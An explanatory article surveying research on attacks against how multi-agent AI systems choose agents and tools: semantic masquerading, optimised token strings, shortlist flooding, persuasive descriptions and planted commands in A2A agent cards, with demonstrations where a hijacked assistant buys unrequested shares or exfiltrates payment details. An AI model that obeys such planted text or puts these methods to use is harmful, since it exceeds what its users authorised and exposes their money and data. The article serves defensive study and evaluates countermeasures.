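# Prompt injection against routing, trust and matching signals in multi-agent systems

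## How a multi-agent system decides who gets a message or a task

A multi-agent system is software in which several AI agents share a job. Each agent is a language model with instructions and tools that acts on tasks and exchanges messages with other agents. One might search for flights while another takes payments. An orchestrator (another agent, or an ordinary program) splits the job, assigns the parts and combines the results. A router picks which agent or model handles a given request. Small systems often use one component as both orchestrator and router.

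The components that route messages and assign tasks can't inspect the candidate agents directly, so they rely on signals such as the similarity between two pieces of text, an agent's description of itself, a rating or a test result. A decision rule turns these signals into a choice, for instance by taking the highest score or asking a language model to pick. A company that builds every agent also controls most of the signals. Once it connects agents built by other people, outsiders write many of the signals, and some of those outsiders want the task or the data that comes with it. The best-known way to exploit this is prompt injection, in which text that a model should treat as data changes its behaviour as an instruction would.

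Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that links an agent to tools such as databases and calculators. The specification on the Model Context Protocol site describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard that Google released in April 2025, links agents to each other. According to Ghumare (2026), *A2A v1.0*, version 1.0 dates from March 2026, and the project moved in August into the Agentic AI Foundation, which also houses MCP. Under A2A, each agent publishes an agent card, a file at a fixed web address that lists the agent's name, skills, location and login requirements. The client learns nothing about the other agent's model, memory or tools, so the card may be nearly all the evidence it has before the first job.

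Few such agents are public so far. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, probed 36.1 million Internet domains and found 310 cards. The directory site APIs.io, in *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, lists 421 providers, but only 258 publish a card that conforms to version 1.0.

### One booking, from request to rating

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book flights and a hotel for three nights in Lisbon. The assistant is the orchestrator. It has a flight agent but no hotel agent, so it has to find one.

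The decision starts at a registry, a catalogue of agents and their descriptions. The signal here is whether an agent is listed. The agent's owner writes the entry, and the registry's operator decides what is required for listing, which can be very little. *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a working draft for the Internet's main standards body, reports that the MCP Registry, a public catalogue of tool servers, checks that a publisher controls the name it publishes under. This check doesn't test the quality of the server.

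A travel service that already knows a hotel chain's domain can skip the registry and fetch the chain's agent card directly. The A2A Project's documentation covers both routes. Jimenez and colleagues sort such cases by who controls the set of candidates. The cases range from an application whose maker bundles a fixed set of agents to an agent that searches the whole Internet, where anybody can offer a service and an attacker has much more opportunity.

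A search now cuts the list, say from 400 agents to five. The signal is a relevance score, which measures how well each agent fits the request, and the rule is to keep the few agents with the highest scores. The score typically compares the wording of the user's request with the wording of the description each agent supplies. A2A offers little help with this step. In the second part of his guide, Ghumare notes that a card lists skills only as names, tags and examples, so a model or the client's own routing table has to do the matching.

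Next, a language model picks one of the five. In A2A, as Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe it, the orchestrator fetches the cards and places their free-text fields in the model's context window (all the text the model has before it when it answers). The model then decides whether to call an agent. A card has 14 possible fields, and the agent's owner writes the free text in the name, description, skills and optional provider entry. The model decides by reading this text, perhaps with a rating beside each card, so there is no formula to inspect. In some marketplaces, the candidates also send in offers with a price, which are another signal they write themselves.

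The orchestrator then hands over the work. In a simple example from Docker's software, a coordinating agent uses a delegation tool that takes the receiving agent's name, the task, and the expected form of the result. The name must be on a list the developer wrote, so the coordinating agent can't delegate to unlisted agents. But the model fills in these fields based on everything in its context at that moment, including text from people who should have no say in which agent is chosen. Google calls this arrangement "LLM-Driven Delegation" in its Agent Development Kit.

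The hotel agent sends back a result. In Docker's design, the coordinator receives it as the tool's response and reads it while deciding what to do next. The hotel agent may have copied some of that text from a web page, in which case the page's author indirectly wrote part of what the coordinator reads. If several agents answer the same question, the system may also apply trust weights, which are numbers for how much each agent's message counts. Otherwise, the model again decides by reading the messages. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* that one agent's output can become another's instruction, evidence, memory or grounds for payment.

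An agent that is given one small task can use it to steer the agent that assigned it, as Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed in a demonstration. A financial assistant asked a remote research assistant for a market news summary. The research assistant delivered the summary but slipped extra requests into the same session, and the financial assistant bought ten shares that its user had never asked for. In an ordinary chat window, the user would have seen only the summary. Unit 42 controlled both agents and had not seen the attack in the wild.

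Finally, the user, the orchestrator or an automatic check rates how the booking went, and a reputation score summarises these ratings for future use. ERC-8004, an Ethereum Improvement Proposal (a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain), defines a shared interface for posting and fetching feedback about agents but leaves the scoring to other services. Whoever posts the feedback may therefore have no connection to whoever writes the scoring formula.

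*The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026) proposes labeling every quality score with its source: the agent itself, the software that monitored its work, a trusted third party, or an outside benchmarking service. Scores from the last three are called attested scores because a source other than the agent measured or vouched for them. A router that treats all four alike gives an agent's rating of itself the same weight as an attested score.

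The simplest way to choose an agent for the next Lisbon trip is to take the one with the highest estimated competence. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) uses this rule, estimating competence separately for each skill from past results. The chosen agent also gains a record from the job, so one wrong choice can become evidence for making the same choice later.

### Why a model can take data for an instruction

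Prompt injection can be direct, where the attacker is the person typing to the model, or indirect, where the attacker has no access to the system but writes something it will later process. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gave an example of the indirect form in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it, which the model does.

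Programs use SQL to query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field such as the name field of a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text separately so that the database never executes the text.

A language model has no separate slot for data. The developer's instructions, the user's request and five strangers' agent cards all arrive as one sequence of tokens (words and word fragments), and the model predicts what comes next from the whole sequence. Nothing in this mechanism marks the cards as information rather than instructions. Developers can label outside text and train models to give priority to the real instructions, and David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder. But the model learns only a tendency, which can fail on wording nobody tried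 in training. David C thinks prompt injection may never get the complete fix that SQL injection got. Zhu and colleagues cite research on structured queries, which tries to give a model separate channels for instructions and data. David C sees such attempts as imposing a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't have.

He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. A router's privilege is the power to assign work, so ordinary code should limit what the model can do with that power, for example by restricting which agents may ever receive a payment task.

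### Three ways to corrupt the decision

An attacker who wants the Lisbon booking can *instruct the model that decides* by putting a command to choose the hotel agent in that agent's card or in a page that the orchestrator reads along the way. This works only where a language model reads the text. A program that only compares word patterns would compare the command like any other text instead of following it.

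Another way is to *write text that suits the scoring function*. The card contains only phrases that travellers tend to use, with no command, and so ranks first in the search. The same approach can work on a model that chooses the best of five descriptions, because the model is also a kind of scoring function, and an attacker can learn its preferences. In a longer taxonomy of attacks through agent cards, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues distinguish explicit instructions from what they call ranking manipulation, such as unsupported accuracy figures. The two can overlap, since a sentence calling an agent the only suitable choice for hotels is partly a claim and partly a command.

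An attacker can also *fabricate the evidence behind a score* without changing any text. It can report false figures for its own quality or submit ratings from Sybil identities, which are many accounts that one party controls and presents as independent. Xia and Wang studied a router that fills gaps in an agent's record using its results on related skills. A single fabricated result in an easy skill was enough to win the tasks in another skill, where the attacker had no record.

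Each of these can end in capture, where an attacker's agent gets a task that an honest decision would have sent elsewhere. Only the first is prompt injection in the strict sense, so defences against planted instructions don't stop the others. A model that ignored every planted instruction would still choose the agent with the best fake record, and a filter that looks for commands would find nothing in a card that had only been tuned to the search. A2A lets an owner sign a card cryptographically, which proves that nobody altered it, but as Ghumare stresses, the client must still decide whether to trust the owner.

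Attackers can also combine these methods, since a request passes through several decisions in a row. Tuned wording gets their agent onto the shortlist of five, a step where a planted instruction would be useless. Invented ratings then make the agent look reputable, and a planted instruction gets the model to choose it.

### Where the attacker stands

The *user* writes the request and, in many systems, the rating too. A user may have reason to attack the routing, for instance to get an expensive model to answer questions that the operator meant for a cheap one.

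An *outside content author* has no account or agent card. This person writes a hotel review, a web page or an e-mail and waits for an agent to fetch it. This takes almost no resources, but the author can't be sure which agent will read the text or what else will be in the context.

A *registered agent* controls far more: its card, its offers and its answers. It can often register again under another name, too. Joining an open system is easy. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues observe that an attacker needs only a cheap domain name and the public A2A specification to publish a malicious card.

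A *compromised honest agent* is the hardest of the four to catch. The attacker breaks into a legitimate provider, or takes control of its agent with injected text, and gains the agent's place on the approved list, its good ratings and its attested test scores. That evidence is real, but it describes the agent before it was compromised. Unit 42 lists a related attack, the rug pull, in which a trusted agent's own operator changes its card or its behaviour after others rely on it.

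Attackers can move between these positions. For example, an outsider who takes control of an honest hotel agent through a web page they wrote can then message the orchestrator with that agent's standing.

### Attack success rate and routing regret

Experiments on these attacks usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended outcome. Suppose an attacker's card competes for 200 hotel requests that would have gone to other agents without the attack. If the router picks the attacker's agent for 130 of them, the attack success rate is 130/200, or 65%.

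An attack's success rate depends on which outcome counts as success. Getting an agent shortlisted is easier than getting it assigned the task, which may in turn be easier than making the orchestrator spend money, so two attacks with the same 65% success rate can have very different effects.

Routing regret measures the loss to the system instead: the true competence it gave up because the router did not choose the best available agent. Xia and Wang define it as an average over *K* skills:

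$$\text{regret} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\max_i \theta_{i,k} - \theta_{a_k,k}\right)$$

Here θ<sub>i,k</sub> is agent *i*'s true competence on skill *k*, from 0 to 1, and *a<sub>k</sub>* is the agent the router chose for that skill. Suppose the router picks the best flight agent (0.9) but assigns hotels to an agent with competence 0.3 when one with 0.8 is available. The losses are 0 and 0.5, so the regret is (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25.

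One of the two numbers can be high while the other is low. An attacker whose agent is nearly as good as the best one could win every task and keep regret close to zero while copying every traveller's passport details. Regret can also be high without an attacker if the router chooses agents poorly. Calculating regret also requires knowing each agent's true competence. An experimenter can set or measure that in advance, but the operator of a live system has only estimates, drawn from the same signals that an attacker may have written.

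## Relevance scores computed from text similarity

The relevance score that cuts the Lisbon search from 400 agents to five usually measures how closely an agent's description resembles the request in wording or meaning, not how well the agent works.

### From text to a shortlist

An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding or a vector. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which several of the experiments below used, produces 1,536 numbers per text. The registry can embed all its descriptions in advance. When a request arrives, the search embeds that too and compares it with each description, most often by cosine similarity:

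$$\text{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The top of the fraction (the dot product) multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom divides by the vectors' lengths, so the score depends only on their directions and runs from −1 to 1. Top-*k* retrieval then keeps the *k* descriptions with the highest scores.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the request for a Lisbon hotel came out as (3, 4), which has length 5.

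| Agent | Vector | Similarity to the request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hostel agent | (5, 12) | 63/65 = 0.97 |
| Hotel chain's agent | (4, 3) | 24/25 = 0.96 |
| Flight agent | (12, 5) | 56/65 = 0.86 |

With *k* = 2, the hostel and the hotel chain make the shortlist. An outsider then registers an agent whose description embeds as (8, 15). The new agent scores 84/85, or 0.99, and takes first place. The hotel chain drops off the shortlist, although its agent has not changed.

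An older method, BM25, scores two texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. Hybrid search combines a keyword score like this with an embedding score. Most of the attacks below targeted searches over documents or tools rather than agents. Relevance is calculated the same way, but those collections are often far larger than today's agent registries.

### Descriptions that imitate requests

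An honest owner writes a description to explain a service, so it may include the company's name, regions and terms. Travellers mention little of this when they ask for a room, so a card made only of their usual phrases can outrank the honest description. *SOK* (2026), a taxonomy of attacks on agent supply chains, calls this "semantic masquerading".

The attacker doesn't need to know the exact request. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, work from the fact that a text's average score over *n* likely requests equals its score against the average request:

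$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\cdot p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\right)\cdot p$$

Here *q<sub>i</sub>* is the embedding of a request and *p* is the embedding of the attacker's text. For vectors of length 1, the dot product is the cosine similarity. A text aimed at the middle of a sample of requests should therefore also score well on similar requests that the attacker has never seen.

Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, tested the simplest version of this attack. In two standard test collections, SciFact (science) and NFCorpus (medicine), they planted texts that only repeated a query. With five such texts per query, a search using the small embedding model BGE-small returned at least one of them in the top ten for every query. When the texts also contained a malicious instruction, the rate stayed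 at 100% on SciFact and fell to 98.8% on NFCorpus.

Knowing part of the query was often enough to get a text into the top ten. On 162 longer SciFact queries, texts containing two randomly chosen query words, about a fifth of the query's meaningful words, reached the top ten for 39.5% of queries. Texts containing four words did so for 89.5%. This test used a hybrid of BM25 and an older embedding method.

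An instruction with no matching text, however, is not retrieved. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) planted one in each of 11 collections, and the search never returned it in the top five. They then added a short string of optimised tokens before the instruction. Their program samples random strings, keeps those that bring the text closest to the query, and samples more like them. It needs only ordinary paid access to the embedding model, which costs about $0.21 per target query for OpenAI's. On most collections, five to ten tokens put the text in the top five almost every time.

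Repeating the query worked less well for Chang and colleagues than for Sung and colleagues, with only about 20% success on one collection. But Chang and colleagues' test was harder, because they planted a single text with a long instruction attached and counted only the top five results.

The attack's success depended most on how well the honest texts already matched the query. On MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages, the fifth-best honest text had an average similarity of 0.75 to the query where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed. The size of the collection made no visible difference. An agent registry with many good hotel descriptions therefore has some protection on hotel queries, but little on queries for a rare service that only one or two agents describe. The attack can also succeed less often if the attacker guesses the wrong embedding model. Strings built on the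 smallest Qwen model tested reached the top five on OpenAI's model only 10% of the time, though strings built on OpenAI's model averaged 74% across the models tested.

One defence is to reject texts that match a query suspiciously well. Sung and colleagues discarded any text containing nearly all of a query's words, which removed the copied queries. But on NFCorpus it also halved the quality of the ranking when there was no attack, from 0.267 to 0.134 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ordering. Queries there are short, so good, legitimate texts often contain every word. In a registry, the same filter could reject a newcomer whose description fits the request.

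Hybrid search is a better defence against strings of optimised tokens, since these may share few words with the query. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) ran 50 attacks on an archive of 67,941 security questions and answers. An attack succeeded if it got two planted documents into the top five results together. With embeddings alone, 38% of attacks succeeded, and none did with hybrid search. When the attack optimised for both keyword and embedding scores, it succeeded in 20–44% of trials.

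I'd be less optimistic about the 0% than Thornton is, though.

On a sample of Wikipedia articles, hybrid search retrieved both planted documents in all 25 attacks. Thornton counts these attacks as failures only because the documents also turned up for nearly every harmless query. Hybrid search also does little against a fluent description that contains the request's own words. It can also put a newcomer at a disadvantage, since writing "lodging" where travellers type "hotel" lowers the keyword half of the score.

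### ToolHijacker: one text to be found and chosen

To succeed, an attacker must get a candidate onto the shortlist and then get the language model to pick it. In *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built an attack called ToolHijacker that targets both steps. The attack concerns tools, but a tool's entry has a name and a free-text description much like an agent card's. Zhu and colleagues treat the attack as a problem of trust in what any tool or service claims it can do.

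The attacker knows which task it wants to capture and can publish one tool. It doesn't know how users will phrase their requests, what else is in the library, how long the shortlist is, or which embedding model and language model the system uses. It can't send test queries either. So it builds a stand-in for the system, with five invented requests, invented competing tools, and its own embedding and language models.

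The malicious description has two parts. The first, *R*, is for retrieval. A language model takes the invented requests and writes a general description of a tool that would serve them all. The second, *S*, is for selection. One model proposes variants of *S*, the stand-in model chooses among the tools, and the program keeps the variants that get the malicious tool chosen most often. This repeats until one variant succeeds for all five requests or the attempts run out. Another version of the attack tunes both parts token by token, using gradients to estimate how changing each token would change the score.

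Shi and colleagues tested seven tasks, each phrased in 100 ways, on two tool libraries: MetaTool, with 199 tools, and ToolBench, with 9,650. The eight target models were four Llama models, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, all since superseded. On ToolBench, the single planted entry reached the top five search results for 95% of requests in the version of the attack without gradients and 97% in the version with them. GPT-4o chose the malicious tool for 96% of all requests on MetaTool and 85% on ToolBench (without gradients). Claude 3 Haiku was the most resistant model, but the lowest success rate against it was 70%. A bare command to select the tool succeeded against GPT-4o only 4% of the time on MetaTool and 27% on ToolBench, partly because the search seldom returned that tool.

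A test on one task with GPT-4o separates the two parts (again without gradients):

| Description contains | Reached the shortlist | Chosen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *R* and *S* | 100% | 99% |
| *R* only | 100% | 5% |
| *S* only | 65% | 63% |

Relevance alone put the planted tool on the shortlist every time, but it was rarely chosen for the task because legitimate tools were on the list too. On this task, the planted tool reached the shortlist every time with each of four embedding models.

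None of the defences worked well. StruQ and SecAlign train a model to ignore instructions that appear inside data, but attacks still succeeded 93–99.7% of the time against a model trained with StruQ and 87–97% of the time with SecAlign. Shi and colleagues also tried known-answer detection, which gives a model a simple instruction followed by the suspect text and treats failure to carry out the instruction as a sign of injection. It missed every malicious description. Perplexity filters, which look for text that a language model finds improbable, missed most of them. The best of these filters, which checks short stretches of text, caught only three of seven in its most favourable setting. On ToolBench it also flagged 3% of the honest entries, or nearly 290 tools. Such filters have little to detect because the malicious descriptions are on topic and mostly read like ordinary ones.

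### Filling every place on the shortlist

The honest tools that beat *R* on its own could do so only because the search had passed them to the model. Suppose a search keeps the five highest-scoring entries, and the best honest hotel agent scores 0.97. One provider registers five agents with nearly identical descriptions, each scoring about 0.99. These take all five places, so any agent the model picks belongs to that provider, however good the model's judgement is.

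Five copies cover only requests close to that one description. *ToolFlood* (Jawad and Brunel, 2026) needs fewer entries per request because each entry serves many requests. A language model wrote 10,000 candidate entries, each based on a random sample of 20 out of 100 likely requests. A program then repeatedly picked the entry close to the most requests that did not yet have five attacking entries near them.

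On a version of ToolBench with 11,759 tools, this took an average of 145 entries per task, about 1.2% of the catalogue. These entries filled all five places for 91% of new requests, and GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini chose an attacker's tool about 95% of the time. Writing the candidates for a whole benchmark cost roughly 25 cents in model fees. A set of 200 entries written without particular requests in mind never filled the list. The effect of a small flood is less clear. In one of Jawad and Brunel's comparisons, 30 entries filled the whole list for 84–88% of requests, but in their breakdown by task the average is only about 41%.

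A longer shortlist helps the defender if the attacker underestimates its length. An attack that aimed to fill five places completely filled 82% of lists when the system kept five entries, but 52% when it kept ten. An attack that aimed for ten places brought the share back to 82%, but needed 311 entries.

Jawad and Brunel then tested defences against 100 planted entries, with GPT-4o making the final choice:

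| Defence | All five places filled | Attacker's tool chosen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 89.4% | 84.8% |
| Prompt-injection filter | 89.4% | 84.8% |
| Hybrid search | 85.6% | 84.2% |
| Removing near-duplicates | 74.6% | 83.6% |
| Reranking for variety | 40.2% | 74.6% |
| Reranking by reputation | 56.2% | 68.8% |
| At most two entries per provider | 0.0% | 41.4% |

(The second figure can be lower than the first because GPT-4o sometimes declined to use any tool.)

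The near-duplicate filter dropped any entry whose similarity to a higher-ranked one exceeded 0.92. That would stop five literal copies, but ToolFlood's entries differ enough to survive. The filter also drops an honest new agent that describes the same service as an established one in similar words, whenever the new agent ranks lower. It can even remove an honest original and keep the copy that outranks it.

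Reranking for variety used maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which takes the most relevant entry first, then marks down each further candidate for resembling those already taken. The first pick was almost always the attacker's. With a different setting, Sung and colleagues found that MMR didn't at all reduce how often planted texts reached the top ten. In a crowded field, MMR can also give a relevant newcomer's place to a less relevant but more unusual agent.

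The reputation test scored each agent as 0.7 times its similarity plus 0.3 times its reputation, with the attacker's reputation set to 0.3 and every other agent's set to 1. This assumes the system has already identified which agents to distrust. An honest newcomer that also started at 0.3 would need a similarity lead of 0.3 × (1 − 0.3)/0.7 = 0.30 to match an established agent's score. In the Lisbon example, even the flight agent's similarity trailed that of the description tuned to hotel requests by only 0.13.

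The cap works best because allowing each provider only two entries leaves at least three places for others. But someone with three accounts can still fill the list by submitting two entries from each. Jawad and Brunel point out that open catalogues such as the MCP Registry require only a free GitHub account or a cheap domain. A cap therefore needs identities that are hard to fake, which also makes it harder for honest newcomers to register. It also hurts companies that run several different agents for the same kind of request.

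### Hubs

In spaces with hundreds of dimensions, a few points are among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others. These hubs occur naturally, but attackers can also make them. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) used 100 random captions to craft one image that ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 test captions, while the most common natural hub ranked first for 102.

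Text is harder to manipulate than an image because it has to consist of words. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that covering queries on every subject took a relatively large number of planted passages. Targeting a single concept, which is all an attacker who wants hotel bookings needs, was much easier. Planted passages making up at most a millionth of the collection appeared in the top results for most queries about the concept. In their experiments, the attacker could read the embedding model's weights, which is realistic for open models.

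They also found that some embedding models were much more vulnerable than others. Models that rank by dot product were more vulnerable than those that use cosine similarity, perhaps because a long vector can have a high dot product even if its direction is slightly off. Contriever, one of the models in ToolHijacker's tests, was unusually easy to attack, so success against it is weak evidence that an attack would work on other models.

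*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that finds hubs by running thousands of sample queries and counting how often each item appears in the top 20 results. The scanner flags items far above the median and also checks whether the queries that return an item come from many unrelated topics. In two collections of about 5,000 images with ten planted hubs each, the ten most suspicious items included nine of the hubs. The 20 most suspicious items included all ten hubs and ten items that were not planted.

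This scan missed hubs aimed at one topic. In a test with ten of them and 15 harmless hubs that matched queries on many topics, none of the ten ranked among the ten most suspicious items. The scan found all ten when it used only sample queries on the targeted topic. A registry operator would therefore have to run separate scans with hotel requests and flight requests.

The basic count separated planted items from honest ones perfectly when planted items made up at most 2% of a collection, but it got worse as their share grew. When they made up 30% of a collection of program code, it was not much better than chance. Five planted entries that are a tiny share of a large registry still make up a quarter of a category with 20 hotel agents.

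False alarms may be manageable. Habler and colleagues found no scores above 10 among a million ordinary web passages. The planted hubs had scored 13–17, though in different and much smaller collections. False alarms could be more common in an agent registry than in a web archive, because a legitimate new agent that handles hotels, flights and trains is supposed to match many different requests. The registry's operator would do better to have a person review flagged agents than to remove them automatically.

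## Language models that choose an agent by reading its description

After the search cuts the Lisbon candidates to five, a language model reads their descriptions and picks one. Commands, boasts and comparisons in those descriptions can all change its choice.

### What the model reads

LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle*, an early demonstration by the security company's SpiderLabs team, shows how simple the model's input can be. The orchestrator joins the developer's standing instructions to use the most appropriate agent, the name and description from every agent's card, and the user's request. The model replies with an agent's name.

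The wording of the cards affects how probable each name is as the reply. Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ToolTweak*, express an attacker's aim in these terms, for tools rather than agents. The attacker looks for the entry *t* that maximises

$$\sum_{q\in Q}P\big(\text{the model calls } t \mid s,\ D\cup\{t\},\ q\big)$$

where *Q* is a set of user requests, *s* is the developer's instructions and *D* holds the competing entries. True competence doesn't appear in the formula. A description that explains why a tool fits the request raises the probability, but so does anything else the model happens to favour.

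A tool's position in the list and its name can both affect whether a model picks it. In preliminary tests, Sneh and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 strongly preferred whichever tool came first, so they shuffled the order in their main experiments. When two identical tools had names that differed only in a final 1 or 2, Qwen2.5-7B picked number 1 in 72.6% of trials and Llama 3.2-3B in 65.6%, averaged over both orders. *BiasBusters* (2025) deals with small differences in phrasing or metadata that can favour one provider's tool over another's even when no attacker is involved.

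Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, ran a similar test on A2A agent cards. They duplicated a flight-booking agent's card, reworded one field, and had GPT-4o and Gemini Pro choose an agent for 106 requests to book plane tickets. The rewording changed length and tone but added no commands.

| Difference between the two cards | Card the models preferred | Share of choices |
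| --- | --- | --- |
| One name three times as long, with the same meaning | Shorter name | 96.7% |
| One description pasted in three times | Repeated description | 89.6% |
| One description positive, the other negative | Positive | about 98% |
| Two descriptions closer in tone | More positive | 84% |

Repeating the description adds no information, yet the original card won no requests in that test. The remaining 10% went to a general orchestrator agent that was also on the list. No provider in a real marketplace describes its own agent negatively, so the 84% is a better guide than the 98% to what would happen there. Qiao and colleagues don't mention shuffling the cards when they describe their method, so position may explain part of these results. Newer models have replaced the two they used.

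*Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) found a smaller effect for skills, which are packages of instructions that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. Agents chose between each original skill and a variant with an altered description. Across all models and four styles of manipulation, they chose the variant 77.6% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference.

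### Commands inside a card

The SpiderLabs demonstration used four dummy agents. Three of them repeated text, reported the weather and converted currencies, respectively. The fourth was a rogue agent whose description claimed that it did everything well and told the model to pick it every time. The tester asked for the value of one pound in dollars. The model's visible reasoning identified the currency agent as the direct fit, but then gave the rogue agent's supposed versatility and the instruction to choose it as reasons to prefer the rogue agent. The model sent the task to the rogue agent.

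This was a single request to a model that LevelBlue doesn't name, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often. The test is also dated, since the cards sat at a file address that A2A replaced in July 2025, according to Ghumare.

LevelBlue considered an attacker who has already broken into one agent on a company's network. At first, the attacker sees only the jobs that agent normally gets. By rewriting the agent's card, the attacker can also draw in jobs meant for other agents, read the data that comes with them, and return slightly wrong answers, such as an altered exchange rate.

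A command in an agent's card can also do damage without changing which agent gets the job. In March 2026, the network-testing company Keysight demonstrated this with a hotel-booking system in *Agent Card Poisoning*. The orchestrator fetches and stores every remote agent's card in advance. When a user asks for a room, it copies all the stored agent cards word for word into the model's planning prompt, alongside the user's name, dates and payment card details. The prompt also lists the model's tools, one of which can send data to any web address. An instruction planted in the hotel agent's card made the model send the whole booking request, including the payment details, to an address the attacker controlled before delegating the booking as normal.

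Keysight gives no success rate, but the design it tested has a weakness whatever the rate, because it puts every stored card into every planning prompt. An instruction in a weather agent's card would reach the model even during a hotel booking, and even if no one ever used the weather agent. The model doesn't need to be able to send data to choose an agent, so a program could make the choice in a separate model call with no tools and pass on only the chosen agent's name.

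### ToolTweak: persuasion by trial and error

Sneh and colleagues' attacker is an ordinary competitor in a tool marketplace. It can rewrite its tool's name and description but not the format of the tool's inputs. It sees the competing entries, a sample of user requests, and marketplace reports of how often agents call its tool.

In each round of the attack, an attacking model writes a new name and description for its tool, a second model chooses among the tools for a batch of requests, and a program counts how often the attacker's tool is chosen. The attacking model receives its earlier attempts and their scores before writing the next version. After ten rounds, the program keeps the version that was chosen most often. The attacking model's instructions call for persuasive wording, implied comparisons with rivals, and biased claims that sound factual.

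The tests covered ten tasks, such as weather forecasts and e-mail validation, with 100 requests for each task. Each task had five suitable tools, so an even split would give each tool 20%. Sneh and colleagues also tried adding a fixed text from earlier research to the end of the tool's description. The text contained praise for the tool, claims that it had a well-known endorser and many users, and an instruction to call it whenever possible.

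ToolTweak tests a defence in which the choosing model rewrites every description in neutral language before it chooses. The table gives the share of requests for which the model chose the attacker's tool, averaged over all tools. In each row, the same model wrote the ToolTweak text and made the choice.

| Model | No attack | ToolTweak | ToolTweak, rewritten | Fixed text | Fixed text, rewritten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
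| DeepSeek Chat | 20% | 82% | 49% | 69% | 30% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 19% | 74% | 63% | 76% | 38% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 20% | 51% | 33% | 89% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 19% | 49% | 30% | 56% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 46% | 34% | 61% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 20% | 34% | 27% | 38% | 20% |

The fixed text beat ten rounds of optimisation on every model except DeepSeek, so an attacker may not need a clever method if nobody edits the descriptions.

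Rewriting the descriptions reversed the ranking of the fixed text and ToolTweak. The fixed text fell close to an even split on three models, because a neutral paraphrase can drop praise and endorsements without losing information about what the tool does. More of ToolTweak's claims survived because they read like facts about the tool. The rewriting also left unchanged the tool's name, which the attacker had chosen too. When the attacker optimised against the rewriting itself, its share rose again, to between 34% and 68%. Sneh and colleagues also found that a perplexity filter couldn't separate ToolTweak's descriptions from honest ones.

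In tests on DeepSeek that varied what the attacker knew, the attacker's tool was still chosen for about 60% of requests when the attacker had only usage statistics and could not see the requests or the competing tools. Most models also showed a large gain after the first rewrite of the tool's description, so a provider could get much of the benefit from one attempt.

Descriptions written by one model often worked on another, and the attack's success depended more on which model chose the tool than on which model wrote the description. DeepSeek picked the attacker's tool about 60% of the time whichever model wrote the description, while Gemini and Llama mostly picked it between 20% and 40% of the time. All six models are small or have since been superseded.

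### Spoofing the Toolbox: an attacker with no feedback

In *Spoofing the Toolbox*, Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) also removed the usage statistics. Their attacker can't query the target system and doesn't know its model, instructions, user requests or tool list. It can only collect public tool descriptions, practise on its own model, and publish the finished entry in an open catalogue.

The attack, called TSA, aims to displace one particular honest tool. Qwen3-8B writes ten variants of that tool's description, and Llama-3.3-70B stands in for the target model, choosing among the tools. ToolTweak's loop reports only how often the attacker won, while TSA also records whether each failure occurred because Llama picked the honest tool, picked an unrelated tool, or used no tool. If Llama picked an unrelated tool, for example, Qwen blends the description with an earlier one that succeeded. Qwen also receives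 lists of past successes and failures, and it makes large changes until something works and small ones afterwards. The process took about four and a half minutes per tool.

Dai and colleagues compared TSA with four earlier attacks on tools from real MCP servers, with ten tools on each list:

| Attacker's description | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-5 | Qwen3.8-27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest text inside a tag marking it important | 48% | 43% | 29% |
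| Advertising-style rewrite (GAPMA) | 43% | 36% | 25% |
| Wording refined by how often it wins (AMA) | 73% | 67% | 74% |
| ToolHijacker | 75% | 81% | 72% |
| TSA | 89% | 92% | 75% |

Only one honest tool on each list fitted the request, so a model picking at random between that tool and the attacker's would choose the attacker's about half the time. The attacks in the first two rows therefore did no better than a plain copy of the honest description might. ToolHijacker relies on an explicit command to select the tool, while AMA mostly describes the tool in attractive terms. The two do about equally well on two of the three models, so removing commands from descriptions would leave strong attacks in place. In ToolHijacker, AMA and TSA, a program kept revising the text according to what a model chose.

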